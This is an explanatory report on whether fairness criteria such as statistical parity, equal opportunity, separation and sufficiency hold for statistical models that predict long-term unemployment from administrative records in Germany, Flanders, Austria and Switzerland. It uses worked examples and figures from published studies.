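# Whether retrospective fairness criteria hold when predicting long-term unemployment from administrative records

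## What is predicted, from which records, and when does a prediction count as fair?

Public employment services help registered jobseekers find work. They cannot give everyone the same amount of help, so many try to identify early who will need it most. Profiling means scoring or sorting jobseekers by their predicted risk of long-term unemployment, usually defined as more than twelve months out of work, though some services use six. Caseworkers can do this by judgement, or the service can apply a few fixed rules. Statistical profiling uses a model fitted to the records of earlier jobseekers. Australia and the United States adopted it in the 1990s, and *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021) lists ten more countries that have since discussed, tested or used it.

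Women and migrants have, on average, worse job prospects, and hiring experiments show that discrimination by employers explains part of the difference. A model that learns from employment histories will learn this difference, including the part due to discrimination. Researchers therefore check such models against fairness criteria, which are conditions that compare the predictions for one group with those for another. They nearly always run the check on existing records, and a criterion tested this way is called retrospective. Checking whether a model meets a retrospective criterion is mostly counting, but interpreting a pass is harder, because the people in those records also had caseworkers, who helped some of them and not others.

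### One case from registration to outcome

A hypothetical woman in a German-speaking Swiss canton loses her job in February and registers as unemployed on 1 March. Her file holds her age, mother tongue, citizenship, past income, the number of months she worked in the last two years, and the unemployment rate in her canton. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) uses all of these variables in a study of Swiss records from 2003. A model uses her data to compute a risk score, such as 0.7, which estimates the probability that she will become long-term unemployed.

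Her caseworker then decides what to do. In the Swiss records the options were vocational training, computer courses, language courses, job-search training, an employment programme, personality training, or nothing. Zezulka and Genin count the first programme that a person receives within six months of registering. About three-quarters of the people in their simulation received none. By the following spring the service can see whether she is still out of work, and only then does the file contain an outcome to set beside the 0.7. (Zezulka and Genin start their twelve months when the programme starts, so their outcome comes somewhat later.)

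A score for 1 March may use only what the employment service knew on that date. Kern, Bach and colleagues (2024), in *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact*, therefore build all 157 of their predictors from information dated at or before entry into unemployment, and Zezulka and Genin leave everything about the caseworker out of the score. The caseworker's choice of programme takes effect between the score and the outcome, so the file shows what happened to the jobseeker under that choice but not what would have happened under a different one.

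A person can receive more than one score. The German study treats each new registration as a new case, as would happen in practice, so someone who loses three jobs in five years appears three times. A proposed Austrian system was designed to score people repeatedly within a single case, at the start, every third month for two years, and again after 30, 36 and 48 months. With 12 scoring times, two outcomes to predict and four populations of jobseekers, the design required 96 separate models.

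### What the records contain and leave out

Administrative records are the data that employment and insurance agencies collect in their ordinary work. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) notes that in Germany they are the main data source for profiling models because they already exist and cover nearly everybody. The German records go back to 1975, cover about 80 per cent of the labour force, and give the exact dates of jobs, benefit payments, job search and programmes. Kern and colleagues used a 2 per cent sample, with more than 62 million entries on 1.8 million people. From these entries they computed summaries such as the number of earlier spells of unemployment, the time since the last job, and the industry and daily wage of that job.

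Swiss records look similar. *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services* (Räz, 2025) uses 57 features from six datasets that the Swiss employment services keep, including data on the jobs a person has held and wants, the region where they are looking for work, and insurance payments. The Austrian service combined social security data with what jobseekers report about themselves when they register.

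The records also have gaps that limit what a model can learn. German records omit the self-employed and civil servants, whose data a different institution handles. Education is recorded so inconsistently that Kern and colleagues use the highest level recorded so far. Räz used no survey answers or aggregate economic indicators. Austrian law lets the employment service collect data on how employers recruit and hire, but *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) found that the profiling system did not use them. Without such data, a model has to predict a person's prospects entirely from features of that person. If employers in a district turn down foreign applicants, the model's data include those applicants' long unemployment but not the employers' decisions.

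Deleting the sensitive column does not fix this. If women and men have different work histories, a model can learn different risks for them even without gender as an input. Language skills can act as a proxy for origin in the same way.

In the German data, an unemployment spell ends when the registration ends. Kern and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that this need not mean the person found a job, since some people stop dealing with the service. Someone who leaves the register in month eight without a job therefore counts as *not* long-term unemployed, and if the model flagged her as high risk, a fairness test will count the flag as an error. Räz instead counts a person as long-term unemployed if she receives benefits in each of the first twelve months. Both definitions measure a person's working life only indirectly, through her dealings with an agency.

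### Two ways to use a score

A score has no effect until someone attaches a decision rule to it. *Fairness After Intervention* (Zezulka, 2023) criticizes formal accounts of fairness because they tend to conflate the prediction with the decision. Unemployment shows why the two should be kept separate, because two neighbouring traditions use nearly the same prediction in opposite ways.

VDAB, the employment service of Flanders, estimates each jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months and ranks those with the lowest chance first. According to Zezulka and Genin, it has used this ranking only to help caseworkers and managers decide whom to contact first. A ranking suits this purpose better than a cutoff at even odds, which would have put most registered jobseekers in the priority group. According to Belga News Agency's *Less than one-fifth of Flemish unemployed have a good chance...*,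 only 18 per cent of some 213,000 registered jobseekers had a better than even chance of work within six months.

The Austrian proposal concentrates help on the middle. The Austrian service, AMS, planned to sort people by two predictions:

- Group A has a chance above 66 per cent of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months. These people get less support, on the ground that they will find jobs anyway.
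- Group C has a chance below 25 per cent of at least 180 days of such work within two years. The service passes them to an outside organisation and spends less on them.
- Group B is everyone else, and gets most of the money for programmes.

The service justified the rule by saying that, in its experience, expensive programmes do little to improve the hiring chances of groups A and C. Predicting who will stay unemployed does not establish this claim about what programmes achieve. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation from the Austrian research institute WIFO, found no systematic evidence that programmes work less well for people with low prospects than for those with middling ones.

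A difference of one percentage point can also determine whether someone gets full support or an outside provider. The service replied that it had set the thresholds so that doubtful cases would tend to fall in group B and keep their support. Austria's data protection authority prohibited the system in 2020, and the case was still before the Supreme Administrative Court when Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues described it in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling: The AMAS Case* (2025).

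Researchers approximate these rules with simpler ones. Kern and colleagues select the top 10 or 25 per cent of risk scores for the high-risk approach and the middle 50 per cent for the Austrian one. Zezulka and Genin define the middle group as the 30th to the 70th percentile.

### Five criteria and a small table

A person's group is $A$, here women ($w$) or men ($m$). The outcome $Y$ is 1 if the person becomes long-term unemployed and 0 if not. $R$ is the risk score, and $\hat{Y} = 1$ means the model flags the person as high risk.

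**Statistical parity** holds if the model flags each group at the same rate:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=w) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=m)$$

**Equal opportunity** holds if, among people who do become long-term unemployed, the model flags each group at the same rate:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=w) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=m)$$

**Separation** adds the same demand for people who do not become long-term unemployed, so that true and false positive rates are both equal:

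$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=w) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=m) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced this condition under the name equalised odds.

**Sufficiency** turns the question round. It holds if people with the same score have the same rate of long-term unemployment in every group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=w) = P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=m) \quad \text{for every } r$$

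One can also test the criterion on flags by replacing $R$ with $\hat{Y}$. The two versions can disagree. If women above the threshold tend to score further above it than men do, flagged women have a higher risk than flagged men, even if a given score corresponds to the same risk for both.

**Consistency** compares individuals and ignores groups. For each person $i$, Kern and colleagues find the five others with the most similar non-sensitive attributes, $N_5(i)$, and measure how far the person's prediction lies from the average of theirs:

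$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat{y}_i - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j \in N_5(i)} \hat{y}_j\right|$$

If the model flags our Swiss jobseeker and three of her five nearest neighbours, her term is $|1 - 0.6| = 0.4$. The measure reaches its best value of 1 when everyone's prediction agrees with their neighbours'. A service that flagged everyone on the register would score 1, so the score means little without a measure of accuracy.

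The four group criteria are easier to tell apart with figures. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men register, and that a year later the records look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term unemployed, with a flag | 30 | 15 |
| Long-term unemployed, no flag | 10 | 5 |
| Not long-term unemployed, with a flag | 10 | 25 |
| Not long-term unemployed, no flag | 50 | 55 |

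The base rate, meaning the share of a group that becomes long-term unemployed, is 40 per cent for women and 20 per cent for men. The criteria, with sufficiency tested on the flags, come out as follows:

| Criterion | Women | Men | Holds? | Needs the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 40/100 = 40% | 40/100 = 40% | Yes | No |
| Equal opportunity | 30/40 = 75% | 15/20 = 75% | Yes | Yes |
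| Separation, true positives | 30/40 = 75% | 15/20 = 75% | | |
| Separation, false positives | 10/60 = 17% | 25/80 = 31% | No | Yes |
| Sufficiency, people with a flag | 30/40 = 75% | 15/40 = 38% | | |
| Sufficiency, people without | 10/60 = 17% | 5/60 = 8% | No | Yes |

So one set of flags passes two criteria and fails two. The service could have checked statistical parity and consistency on the day it computed the scores, because both use only attributes and predictions. It would have had to wait for the outcomes to check the other three.

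Statistical parity also differs from the other criteria in that a perfect model can fail it. A model that flagged exactly the 40 women and 20 men who stay unemployed would meet equal opportunity, separation and sufficiency, but miss statistical parity by 20 points. Achterhold and colleagues raise the related objection that equal access to support presumes equal chances on the labour market, and that a rule based on equal access would neglect real differences in need. In favour of statistical parity, Kern and colleagues treat support as something no one should be excluded from because of group membership. They also use a conditional version, which compares only people with the same level of education.

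The meaning of some fairness criteria depends on which outcome a study codes as 1. Achterhold and colleagues follow the Austrian system and predict *re-employment*, so their "positive" is a person who finds work, and equal opportunity compares the people who found a job. In the table above, the model correctly leaves 50 of the 60 women who found a job without a flag (83 per cent), and 55 of the 80 men who did (69 per cent). Equal opportunity therefore fails under this coding, although it held when long-term unemployment was coded as 1. Separation does not change, because it covers both outcomes. The coding also changes who counts as a false positive. In Austria, false positives are people who wrongly miss out on a high-risk flag, while Desiere and Struyven (2020), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, are concerned about people in Flanders who find work despite having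 a high-risk flag.

### When a flag helps and when it hurts

In the table, 25 men and 10 women were flagged but did not become long-term unemployed. Under the Flemish rule, they hear from a caseworker sooner than they needed to and perhaps take a training place that someone else could have used, which burdens the service and whoever waits behind them. Under the Austrian rule, if we read the flag as assignment to group C, the same 35 people mistakenly lose access to the service's own programmes. Men have the higher false positive rate here, which is an advantage for them under the Flemish rule and a disadvantage under the Austrian one.

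The effect of being missed also reverses between the two kinds of system. Ten women and five men stayed unemployed but were never flagged. A Flemish-style queue puts them at the back. An Austrian-style system will place some of them in group B, where they get full support, because the model underestimated their risk.

What equal opportunity equalises therefore depends on how the flag is used. The criterion requires that women and men who will need help have the same chance of being flagged, which is a chance of getting help if the flag brings it and of losing help if the flag takes it away. Zezulka and Genin distinguish doves, who send training to those at the highest risk, from hawks, who withhold it from them as hopeless cases, and doubt that anyone can call a predictor fair without knowing which group will use it.

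This also affects the choice of measure. If a service selects the middle half of the scores, a woman with a very high score who stays unemployed looks like a missed case, even though the rule deliberately excluded her. In their 2021 paper, Kern and colleagues avoided this problem by using only measures that compare predictions with one another. In 2024 they added the difference in false negative rates, which expresses equal opportunity in terms of missed cases. In the table, the false negative rate is 25 per cent for both groups.

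Jobseekers may not welcome a flag even when it leads to a programme. American states use profiling to identify people likely to exhaust their unemployment benefits, who must then attend re-employment workshops. According to the lecture slides *Digitalisation in Public Employment and Guidance Services*, the seriousness of discrimination depends partly on whether the service supports jobseekers or monitors them. The rates in a fairness table do not show whether a group that is flagged too often is getting extra coaching or extra surveillance.

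### Two senses of "retrospective", and two times to judge

Zezulka and Genin call a criterion retrospective when it applies to the situation before anybody uses the model. In the German study, for example, Kern and colleagues trained models on unemployment spells from 2010 to 2015 and tested them on spells from 2016, when no caseworker saw the scores. Zezulka and Genin contrast this with prospective fairness, which judges a system by how its use is likely to change real inequalities, such as by widening or narrowing the gap between women and men in long-term unemployment.

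In ordinary speech, though, a test is also retrospective if a service starts using its model, waits, and then compares the flags with what happened to people. This test may use the same formula, but the model may have affected the outcomes. In 2016 the German scores could not influence who got a programme. Once caseworkers consult a score, it can change their decisions, which can change the outcomes the service later uses to check the score. This report labels the two kinds of test "before use" and "after use" where the difference matters.

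A judgement of fairness can be ex ante, based on what the service knew when it made the prediction or the decision, or ex post, based on what happened afterwards. Suppose the Swiss jobseeker with a score of 0.7 finds work in June. Her flag was a false positive ex post, but it may have been sound ex ante, since three in ten people with an accurate score of 0.7 will not become long-term unemployed, and nobody could tell in March that she would be one of them. The documents behind the Austrian system use the same terms. Allhutter and colleagues report that its developers described a person's score as her ex ante prospects, and chose the thresholds by how well they matched successful and unsuccessful integration ex post.

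Old records can support an ex ante judgement of fairness, so a retrospective assessment is not necessarily an ex post one. If, across thousands of closed cases, 70 per cent of both the women and the men with a score of 0.7 became long-term unemployed, that is evidence that the service treated its information about both groups evenly at the time. Sufficiency is a test of this kind because it groups people by their score, which the caseworker could have seen at the time. Separation and equal opportunity are ex post criteria because they group people by whether they stayed unemployed, which was not yet known when the score was calculated.

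## Do fairness criteria hold on German employment records?

Statistical parity fails on German records, clearly between nationality groups and by a smaller margin between genders. The direction of the nationality gap depends on which scores a service acts on. Equal opportunity also fails by nationality. These results come from a single project, which Kern and colleagues first published as a preprint in 2021, using only criteria that compare predictions with one another. For the 2024 journal version, they added a second test year, models that use gender and nationality as predictors, and a comparison of missed cases between groups. Most of the exact fairness figures are in the preprint, because the journal version presents its own as plots.

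No German jobseeker has received these scores. Caseworkers assess a person's prospects themselves, and before 2017 they also sorted people into six profiles, three for people they expected to need more than twelve months to find work. The federal employment agency's January 2026 list of its main AI applications includes chatbots, document recognition for child benefit claims and quality checks on training courses, but no score for the risk of long-term unemployment (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, 2026). Kern and colleagues could not reconstruct the caseworkers' assessments from the records, so they could not test whether a model would be fairer than the caseworkers.

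### The spells and the models

From the 2 per cent sample, Kern and colleagues kept unemployment spells that began between 2010 and 2016. Reforms between 2002 and 2005 had changed how the agency supported jobseekers, and new types of data entered the records around the same time, so they left out the years before 2010. They also excluded spells that began in 2017, because the records ended before all of these could reach twelve months. This left 643,690 spells from 303,724 people. (*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) uses a later edition of the sample, running to 2021, to study how a service should allocate limited support.)

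Under German law, someone is long-term unemployed after more than a year of continuous unemployment. Time in a programme does not interrupt the year, nor does a break of up to six weeks for illness or another reason. By this definition, 15.2 per cent of the spells became long-term. The share of people who became long-term unemployed is higher, at 26.1 per cent, because someone with several spells needs only one long one to count.

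Non-Germans' share of spells rose from 7.4 per cent in 2010 to 20.5 per cent in 2016. The group shares in the preprint's appendix imply that about 18 per cent of non-Germans' spells became long-term in 2010, against 15 per cent of Germans', but that by 2016 the figures were about 11 and 13 per cent. Kern and colleagues therefore trained the models mostly on years when non-Germans had a higher base rate than Germans, and tested them on a year when this was reversed.

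For training, they drew 20,000 spells from each year from 2010 to 2015, and they tested the models on all 89,710 spells from 2016. The journal version repeats the exercise one year earlier, with training data from 2010 to 2014 and 86,692 test spells from 2015. Both versions compare four types of model:

- Logistic regression gives each predictor a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.
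- Penalised logistic regression does the same but shrinks the weights, which limits the influence of predictors that add little.
- A random forest averages many large decision trees, each grown on a different random draw from the data.
- Gradient boosting builds small trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left.

Each model gives every spell a risk score, and one of three rules then flags the top 10 per cent, the top 25 per cent or the middle 50 per cent of scores. Kern and colleagues assume that flagged people become eligible for a programme, so under all three rules a group with fewer flags gets less access to help.

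### How accurate the models are

The area under the ROC curve, a common measure of accuracy, depends only on the ranking, not on the rules. It is the probability that a randomly chosen long-term spell has a higher score than a randomly chosen shorter one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the 2016 data, logistic regression reached 0.70, penalised regression and the random forest 0.76, and gradient boosting 0.77. Models in other countries have scored between 0.63 and 0.83.

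Once a rule sets the cutoff, gradient boosting performs as follows:

| Gradient boosting, 2016 | Top 10% | Top 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged spells that became long-term | 37% | 30% |
| Long-term spells that had a flag | 29% | 58% |
| All spells predicted correctly | 85% | 77% |

The high figure in the last row is nearly useless here, because only 12.8 per cent of the 2016 spells became long-term and a service that flagged nobody would be right 87 per cent of the time. The first two rows are more informative. Spells flagged under the top 10 per cent rule are roughly three times as likely to become long-term as the average spell (37 against 13 per cent), but the rule misses seven in ten of the people who will need help. With so many people missed, it matters a good deal whether they are spread evenly across groups.

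Kern and colleagues leave the middle rule out of their comparison of accuracy between groups, because it deliberately passes over the likeliest cases.

### Parity under the three rules

The table below shows statistical parity differences in the 2016 data, in percentage points. A positive number means the model flagged the group more often than its comparison group. The table compares women with men, non-Germans with Germans, and non-German men and non-German women each with all other jobseekers. The first row gives the differences in actual long-term unemployment.

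| | Women | Non-Germans | Non-German men | Non-German women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual outcome | +1 | −2 | −5 | +2 |
| Gradient boosting, top 10% | +3 | −6 | −8 | −1 |
| Gradient boosting, top 25% | +7 | −12 | −17 | 0 |
| Gradient boosting, middle 50% | −3 | +23 | +25 | +13 |
| Logistic regression, top 10% | +2 | −7 | −8 | −3 |
| Logistic regression, top 25% | +3 | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| Logistic regression, middle 50% | 0 | +20 | +19 | +17 |

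The three rows for gradient boosting use the same people and scores, and differ only in the rule. Non-Germans are flagged 12 points less often than Germans under the top 25 per cent rule, but 23 points more often under the middle 50 per cent rule. Women are flagged 7 points more often than men under the first rule and 3 points less often under the second. The gap for non-German women is almost zero under the high-risk rules but large under the middle rule. The random forest and penalised regression show the same pattern. Logistic regression differs under the top 25 per cent rule, where its gap by nationality almost disappears.

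The reversal happens because non-Germans' scores cluster in the middle. The differences in the table imply that gradient boosting places about 68 per cent of non-Germans' spells in the middle half of scores, against 45 per cent of Germans'. Germans are over-represented among both the highest and the lowest predicted risks, so a rule favours them if it selects from the top and favours non-Germans if it selects from the middle.

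The same figures show that a service could reach parity by nationality just by changing the cutoff. The top 25 per cent and the middle 50 per cent together make up the top 75 per cent, so we can add the two gaps. A service that flagged three-quarters of all spells would flag non-Germans about 11 points *more* often than Germans. Since the gap is −12 at a cutoff of 25 per cent and +11 at 75 per cent, it must pass through zero in between. Kern and colleagues plot the gap for every cutoff and find this change of sign. Parity at that point would not be evidence that the model had become better at recognising non-Germans who need help.

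In the journal version, Kern and colleagues judge that the top 10 per cent rule comes closest to the true differences between groups. This is generally true in percentage points, though a rule that flags few people cannot produce a large gap in points. When the difference between Germans and non-Germans is measured as a ratio, this rule distorts it most. Non-Germans' actual rate of long-term unemployment was about five-sixths of the Germans' rate. Under the top 10 per cent rule, gradient boosting flags about 5 per cent of non-Germans' spells and 11 per cent of Germans', a ratio of less than half. Under the top 25 per cent rule, it flags about 15 and 27 per cent, a ratio of a little over half.

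Education explains part of the gap. Among people with a high school diploma, gradient boosting with the top 25 per cent rule produces a 7-point shortfall for non-Germans instead of 12, and a 1-point shortfall for women instead of a 7-point surplus. Under the middle rule, the surplus for non-Germans in this group is 19 points instead of 23. Education accounts for more of the gap by nationality in the 2015 test data.

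A service may have reason to keep some of these gaps. Under the German Social Code, employment support should improve women's chances to remove existing disadvantages. In the preprint, Kern and colleagues point out that a service could accept a model that flags women more often for this purpose. In the journal version, they suggest that developers should aim for equally accurate predictions across groups and that differences in flag rates should be dealt with when support is allocated. The shortfall for non-Germans under the high-risk rules is harder to defend, since it takes help away from a group that already faces discrimination in hiring.

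### What did not close the gap

None of the preprint's models used gender or nationality as a predictor. The gaps in the table arose anyway, because other predictors correlate with both.

The journal version also trains every model with gender and nationality as predictors, which adds little accuracy. The area under the ROC curve for gradient boosting moves from 0.770 to 0.771 in the 2016 data. In a summary for a 2023 workshop, Kern and colleagues reported that accuracy was lower for foreign-born jobseekers whichever set of predictors they used, so leaving out the sensitive columns did not secure parity in these data.

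Training on recent data alone did not help much either. Kern and colleagues reasoned that discriminatory practices might be more common in older records, so a model trained only on 2015 would be less likely to learn them. The area under the curve for gradient boosting fell slightly, to 0.763. Under the top 25 per cent rule, gradient boosting's shortfall for non-Germans shrank from 12 points to 8, but the random forest's stayed at 13 and penalised regression's grew from 9 to 10. Under the middle rule, all three models still gave non-Germans a surplus of 21 to 26 points when trained on 2015 alone. Using only recent data does have a practical advantage, since a service could retrain every year on fresh records and lose little accuracy.

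Consistency, the measure that compares each person's flag with those of five similar people, is the one criterion on which the high-risk rules look good. Gradient boosting scores 0.93 under the top 10 per cent rule, 0.89 under the top 25 per cent rule and 0.77 under the middle rule. Kern and colleagues conclude that similar jobseekers are more likely to get different predictions under the middle rule. Part of this drop is arithmetic, however. If a service flagged a share $p$ of people at random, the expected score would be

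$$1 - 2p(1-p)$$

which is 0.82 for 10 per cent, 0.63 for 25 per cent and 0.50 for half. A rule that flags few people scores well even when it picks them by lottery, because most people and most of their neighbours have no flag. All three rules beat their lottery by a clear margin, and the top 10 per cent rule, which has the highest score, gains the least over its own.

### What the preprint left untested

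The preprint compares only predictions, so it reports no test of equal opportunity, separation or sufficiency. A gap between groups in flag rates could reflect a real difference in risk, model error, or both.

The preprint's numbers settle slightly more than its authors tested. People who have a flag and become long-term unemployed enter two calculations, the share of long-term cases that the model finds and the share of flags that prove correct. For any group $a$ this gives

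$$\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a)}{P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=a)} = \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)}{P(Y=1 \mid A=a)}$$

Equal opportunity requires the model to flag the same share of long-term cases in both groups. Sufficiency, tested on the flags, requires the same share of flagged people to become long-term unemployed in both groups. The first share divided by the second equals the flag rate divided by the base rate, so if both criteria held, this ratio would also be the same in both groups. For gradient boosting and the top 25 per cent rule, it is about 15/11, or 1.4, for non-Germans and about 27/13, or 2.1, for Germans, so at least one criterion must fail. Either the model finds long-term cases among non-Germans only two-thirds as often as among Germans, or flagged non-Germans become long-term unemployed one and a half times as often as flagged Germans, or there is some combination of the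 two differences.

In the journal version, the false negative rate (the share of long-term cases not flagged as high-risk) is higher for non-Germans than for Germans under both high-risk rules. The difference is larger in the 2016 data than in the 2015 data, and is particularly large for non-German men. Equal opportunity and separation therefore both fail by nationality.

Under the middle rule, the false negative rate is lower for non-Germans. This is only weak evidence that the model works better for them, because the long-term cases that the rule excludes by design count as missed, and Germans are over-represented in the top quarter of scores.

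Kern and colleagues also compare accuracy by group, using balanced accuracy and the F1 score. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of long-term spells and the share of shorter spells that the model classifies correctly. The F1 score combines the share of long-term spells that the model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Both scores are about the same for women as for jobseekers overall, lower for non-Germans, and lower still for non-German men. The pattern appears in both test years, so unusual conditions in 2016 cannot fully explain it.

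One possible reason non-Germans cluster in the middle of the scores is that recent arrivals have short German records. The models rely heavily on past employment, job search and benefit payments, and a person who came to Germany two years ago cannot have ten years of records on any of these. The models might give such a person a middling risk score mainly because the records contain little about them. Neither version tests this explanation.

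The journal version still does not report false positive rates by group, so readers cannot see how often each group is wrongly flagged. It also does not test sufficiency, which would mean checking whether Germans and non-Germans with the same score, such as 0.4, become long-term unemployed equally often. Balanced accuracy and F1 cannot replace these tests, because each combines two kinds of error into one number.

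The groups are also coarse. The journal version often uses the term "foreign-born", but the variable is nationality, so an immigrant with a German passport counts as German. Kern and colleagues examine only gender, nationality and their combination, and suggest that their results may be a lower bound on the bias in such models.

### How the choice of model changes who is flagged

The rule is a visible policy decision that officials can debate. The choice of model also affects who gets help, though it looks like a technical matter. *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling* (Bach, Kern and colleagues, 2023) used the same records and the same four model types to compare which spells each model flags.

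They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of spells on both lists by the number on at least one. Under the top 10 per cent rule, each list contains 8,972 spells. Penalised regression and gradient boosting are almost equally good at ranking (0.76 and 0.77), but their lists have a similarity of only 0.56, so about 2,500 of the spells on each list are missing from the other. Even for the random forest and gradient boosting, the most similar pair at 0.65, about 1,900 spells on each list are missing from the other. Under the top 25 per cent rule, the similarity of that pair rises to 0.81, while logistic regression and gradient boosting have a similarity of 0.53.

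The lists differ because age is the most important predictor for both tree-based models, whereas the two regressions depend more on past unemployment and work history. Logistic regression flags the oldest group under the top 10 per cent rule, with an average age of almost 48 compared with 45 or 46 for the other models, but the youngest group under the top 25 per cent rule, at 40 compared with about 44. A jobseeker in her fifties might gain or lose a training place because an analyst chose one standard method over another of similar accuracy.

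Nationality shows the same effect. Non-Germans make up 20.5 per cent of the 2016 spells. Under the top 10 per cent rule, all four models give them 9 to 11 per cent of the flags, so the choice of model hardly matters. Under the top 25 per cent rule, their share of the flags is 12 per cent with gradient boosting or the random forest, 15 per cent with penalised regression and 21 per cent with logistic regression. Bach and colleagues found a similar pattern when they let the models use gender and nationality directly.

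Logistic regression with the top 25 per cent rule is the only combination in the study that comes close to statistical parity by nationality. A service that chose its model by this criterion would choose the weakest of the four models, which finds 48 per cent of long-term cases, compared with 58 per cent for gradient boosting. Kern and colleagues report in the journal version that logistic regression also has the largest drop in accuracy for disadvantaged groups, especially under this rule.

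## Do they hold in Flanders, Austria and Switzerland, and could any model satisfy them all?

The German study does not report false positives by group, but researchers in Flanders, Austria and Switzerland have measured them. These errors fall unevenly by origin in Flanders, by gender in Austria and by age in Switzerland. Better models could close part of these gaps. Another part comes from the groups' different base rates, and as long as those differ, no model can satisfy all the group criteria at once.

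### Origin in Flanders

VDAB, the Flemish employment service, was gradually replacing a rule-based system with a machine learning model when Desiere and Struyven obtained the output of the January 2018 version. *The profiling system of the PES in Flanders using artificial intelligence* (Struyven, 2020) reports the test, which covers all 288,765 people who newly registered in 2016. The outcome is whether a person found work of at least 28 days within six months, half the period used in Germany. The model's data include past unemployment, work experience, languages, studies, preferred jobs and how actively people use their online account, for example to update a CV.

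The test compares three ways to label 33.8 per cent of these people as high-risk. The first picks them at random, the second takes everyone with low skills, and the third takes everyone whose chance of work is below 45 per cent according to the model. A false positive is someone labelled high-risk who found work. Desiere and Struyven measure discrimination as the false positive rate for people of foreign origin divided by the rate for people of Belgian origin.

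| | Random | Low-skilled | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Belgian origin | 51.5% | 59.4% | 65.4% |
| Accuracy, foreign origin | 45.8% | 51.5% | 66.0% |
| False positive rate, Belgian origin | 34.0% | 23.2% | 14.8% |
| False positive rate, foreign origin | 34.1% | 42.9% | 38.9% |
| Ratio of false positive rates | 1.00 | 1.85 | 2.63 |

Separation clearly fails. Among people who found work, the model had labelled 39 per cent of those of foreign origin as high-risk, against 15 per cent of those of Belgian origin. The ratio between these false positive rates is higher than under the low-skilled rule, even though the model wrongly labels fewer people in both groups. This is because the model's false positive rate is lower than the rule's by more than a third for people of Belgian origin, but by only about a tenth for people of foreign origin.

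Accuracy is almost the same for both groups, so a service that compared only accuracy would have found nothing wrong. But calculations from the table show that the model makes opposite errors for the two groups. The accuracy of a random label depends only on the shares of people who are labelled and who stay out of work. The first column therefore implies that about 45 per cent of people of Belgian origin and 63 per cent of people of foreign origin found no work within six months. With these rates, the last column implies that the model labelled about 42 per cent of the people of Belgian origin who stayed out of work and 69 per cent of those of foreign origin.

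Equal opportunity therefore fails too, but here the model misses more people of *Belgian* origin. These people would wait longer in VDAB's queue for a call they needed. Desiere and Struyven's measure of discrimination does not include this error.

The labels come closer to meeting sufficiency. By the same arithmetic, about 70 per cent of labelled people of Belgian origin and 75 per cent of those of foreign origin stayed out of work. Among unlabelled people, the shares were about 36 and 46 per cent.

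According to Achterhold and colleagues' summary of the Flemish findings, the model was more likely to predict a high risk for people of foreign origin, older jobseekers and people with disabilities. For all three groups, the ratio of false positive rates was also more unequal than under a simple rule.

The ratio also depends on the cutoff. A cutoff of 45 per cent gives the highest accuracy. At a much lower cutoff, the model labels few people, most of them of foreign origin, and discrimination by this measure is high. Struyven concludes that VDAB could raise the cutoff to match the accuracy of a simple rule while discriminating less. Raising it all the way would bring the ratio to 1, because the model would label everyone.

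### Gender in Austria

The Austrian system, AMAS, openly used gender as a variable. In the model that its developers published as an illustration, being a woman lowers the predicted chance of work, with a coefficient of −0.14. Another variable, for care obligations, applies only to women. According to *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, the head of the employment service defended this choice on the grounds that care obligations had minimal impact on men's job prospects in the data. The service maintained that the system captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market.

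An accurate description of average chances can still be a poor basis for treating an individual. Allhutter and colleagues object that the model treats women as a homogeneous group, although employers in some sectors prefer women. The service first cited a policy of equal funding for women and men as a protection against discrimination, but that policy later ended.

The service's documentation reported precision, the share of predictions of a given kind that prove correct, for nine selected groups. The values ranged from 80 to 91 per cent and differed slightly between women and men. For people with a "migration background", it gave a figure six months into a case but none for the start, when their records contain the least information. Similar precision for women and men is relevant to sufficiency, but it does not show whether the model makes a given wrong prediction more often for one gender.

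Achterhold and colleagues were the first to test the model on data about real jobseekers. They used a survey of people aged 18 to 28 who registered as unemployed in Vienna between April and September 2014, linked to administrative records, and kept the 678 who were under 25. They rebuilt the model for young adults from published regression coefficients, because AMAS itself sorted people into cells by their attributes and the details are not public. The outcome was 90 days of work within seven months. The service could not assign young adults to group C, so the model assigns them only to group A, which gets less support, or group B.

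Being a woman raises a young adult's predicted chance of work (coefficient 0.20), but a woman's care obligations lower it (−1.05). Suppose a young man has a predicted chance of 65 per cent, just under the 66 per cent needed for group A. A childless woman with an otherwise identical record has a chance of 69 per cent and goes into group A. If she has a child, her chance drops to 44 per cent and she goes into group B. If the man has a child, his chance stays at 65 per cent, because the audit, like AMAS, sets the care variable to zero for all men.

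The rebuilt model was right for 67 per cent of the people in the test data. Only about a third of those in the test data found work, so a model that placed nobody in group A would have been right about as often. Half of the people the rebuilt model placed in group A found work, whereas the documentation had reported a precision of 73 per cent.

The model placed women in group A 19 percentage points more often than men. Combined with the ratio of the two rates, which Achterhold and colleagues also report, this gap implies that about 21 per cent of women and under 2 per cent of men went into group A. Women did find work more often, but only by 9 points (about 39 against 30 per cent). Among people who did not find work, the model wrongly placed women in group A 19 points more often than men. The women wrongly placed there would have lost priority for support they needed.

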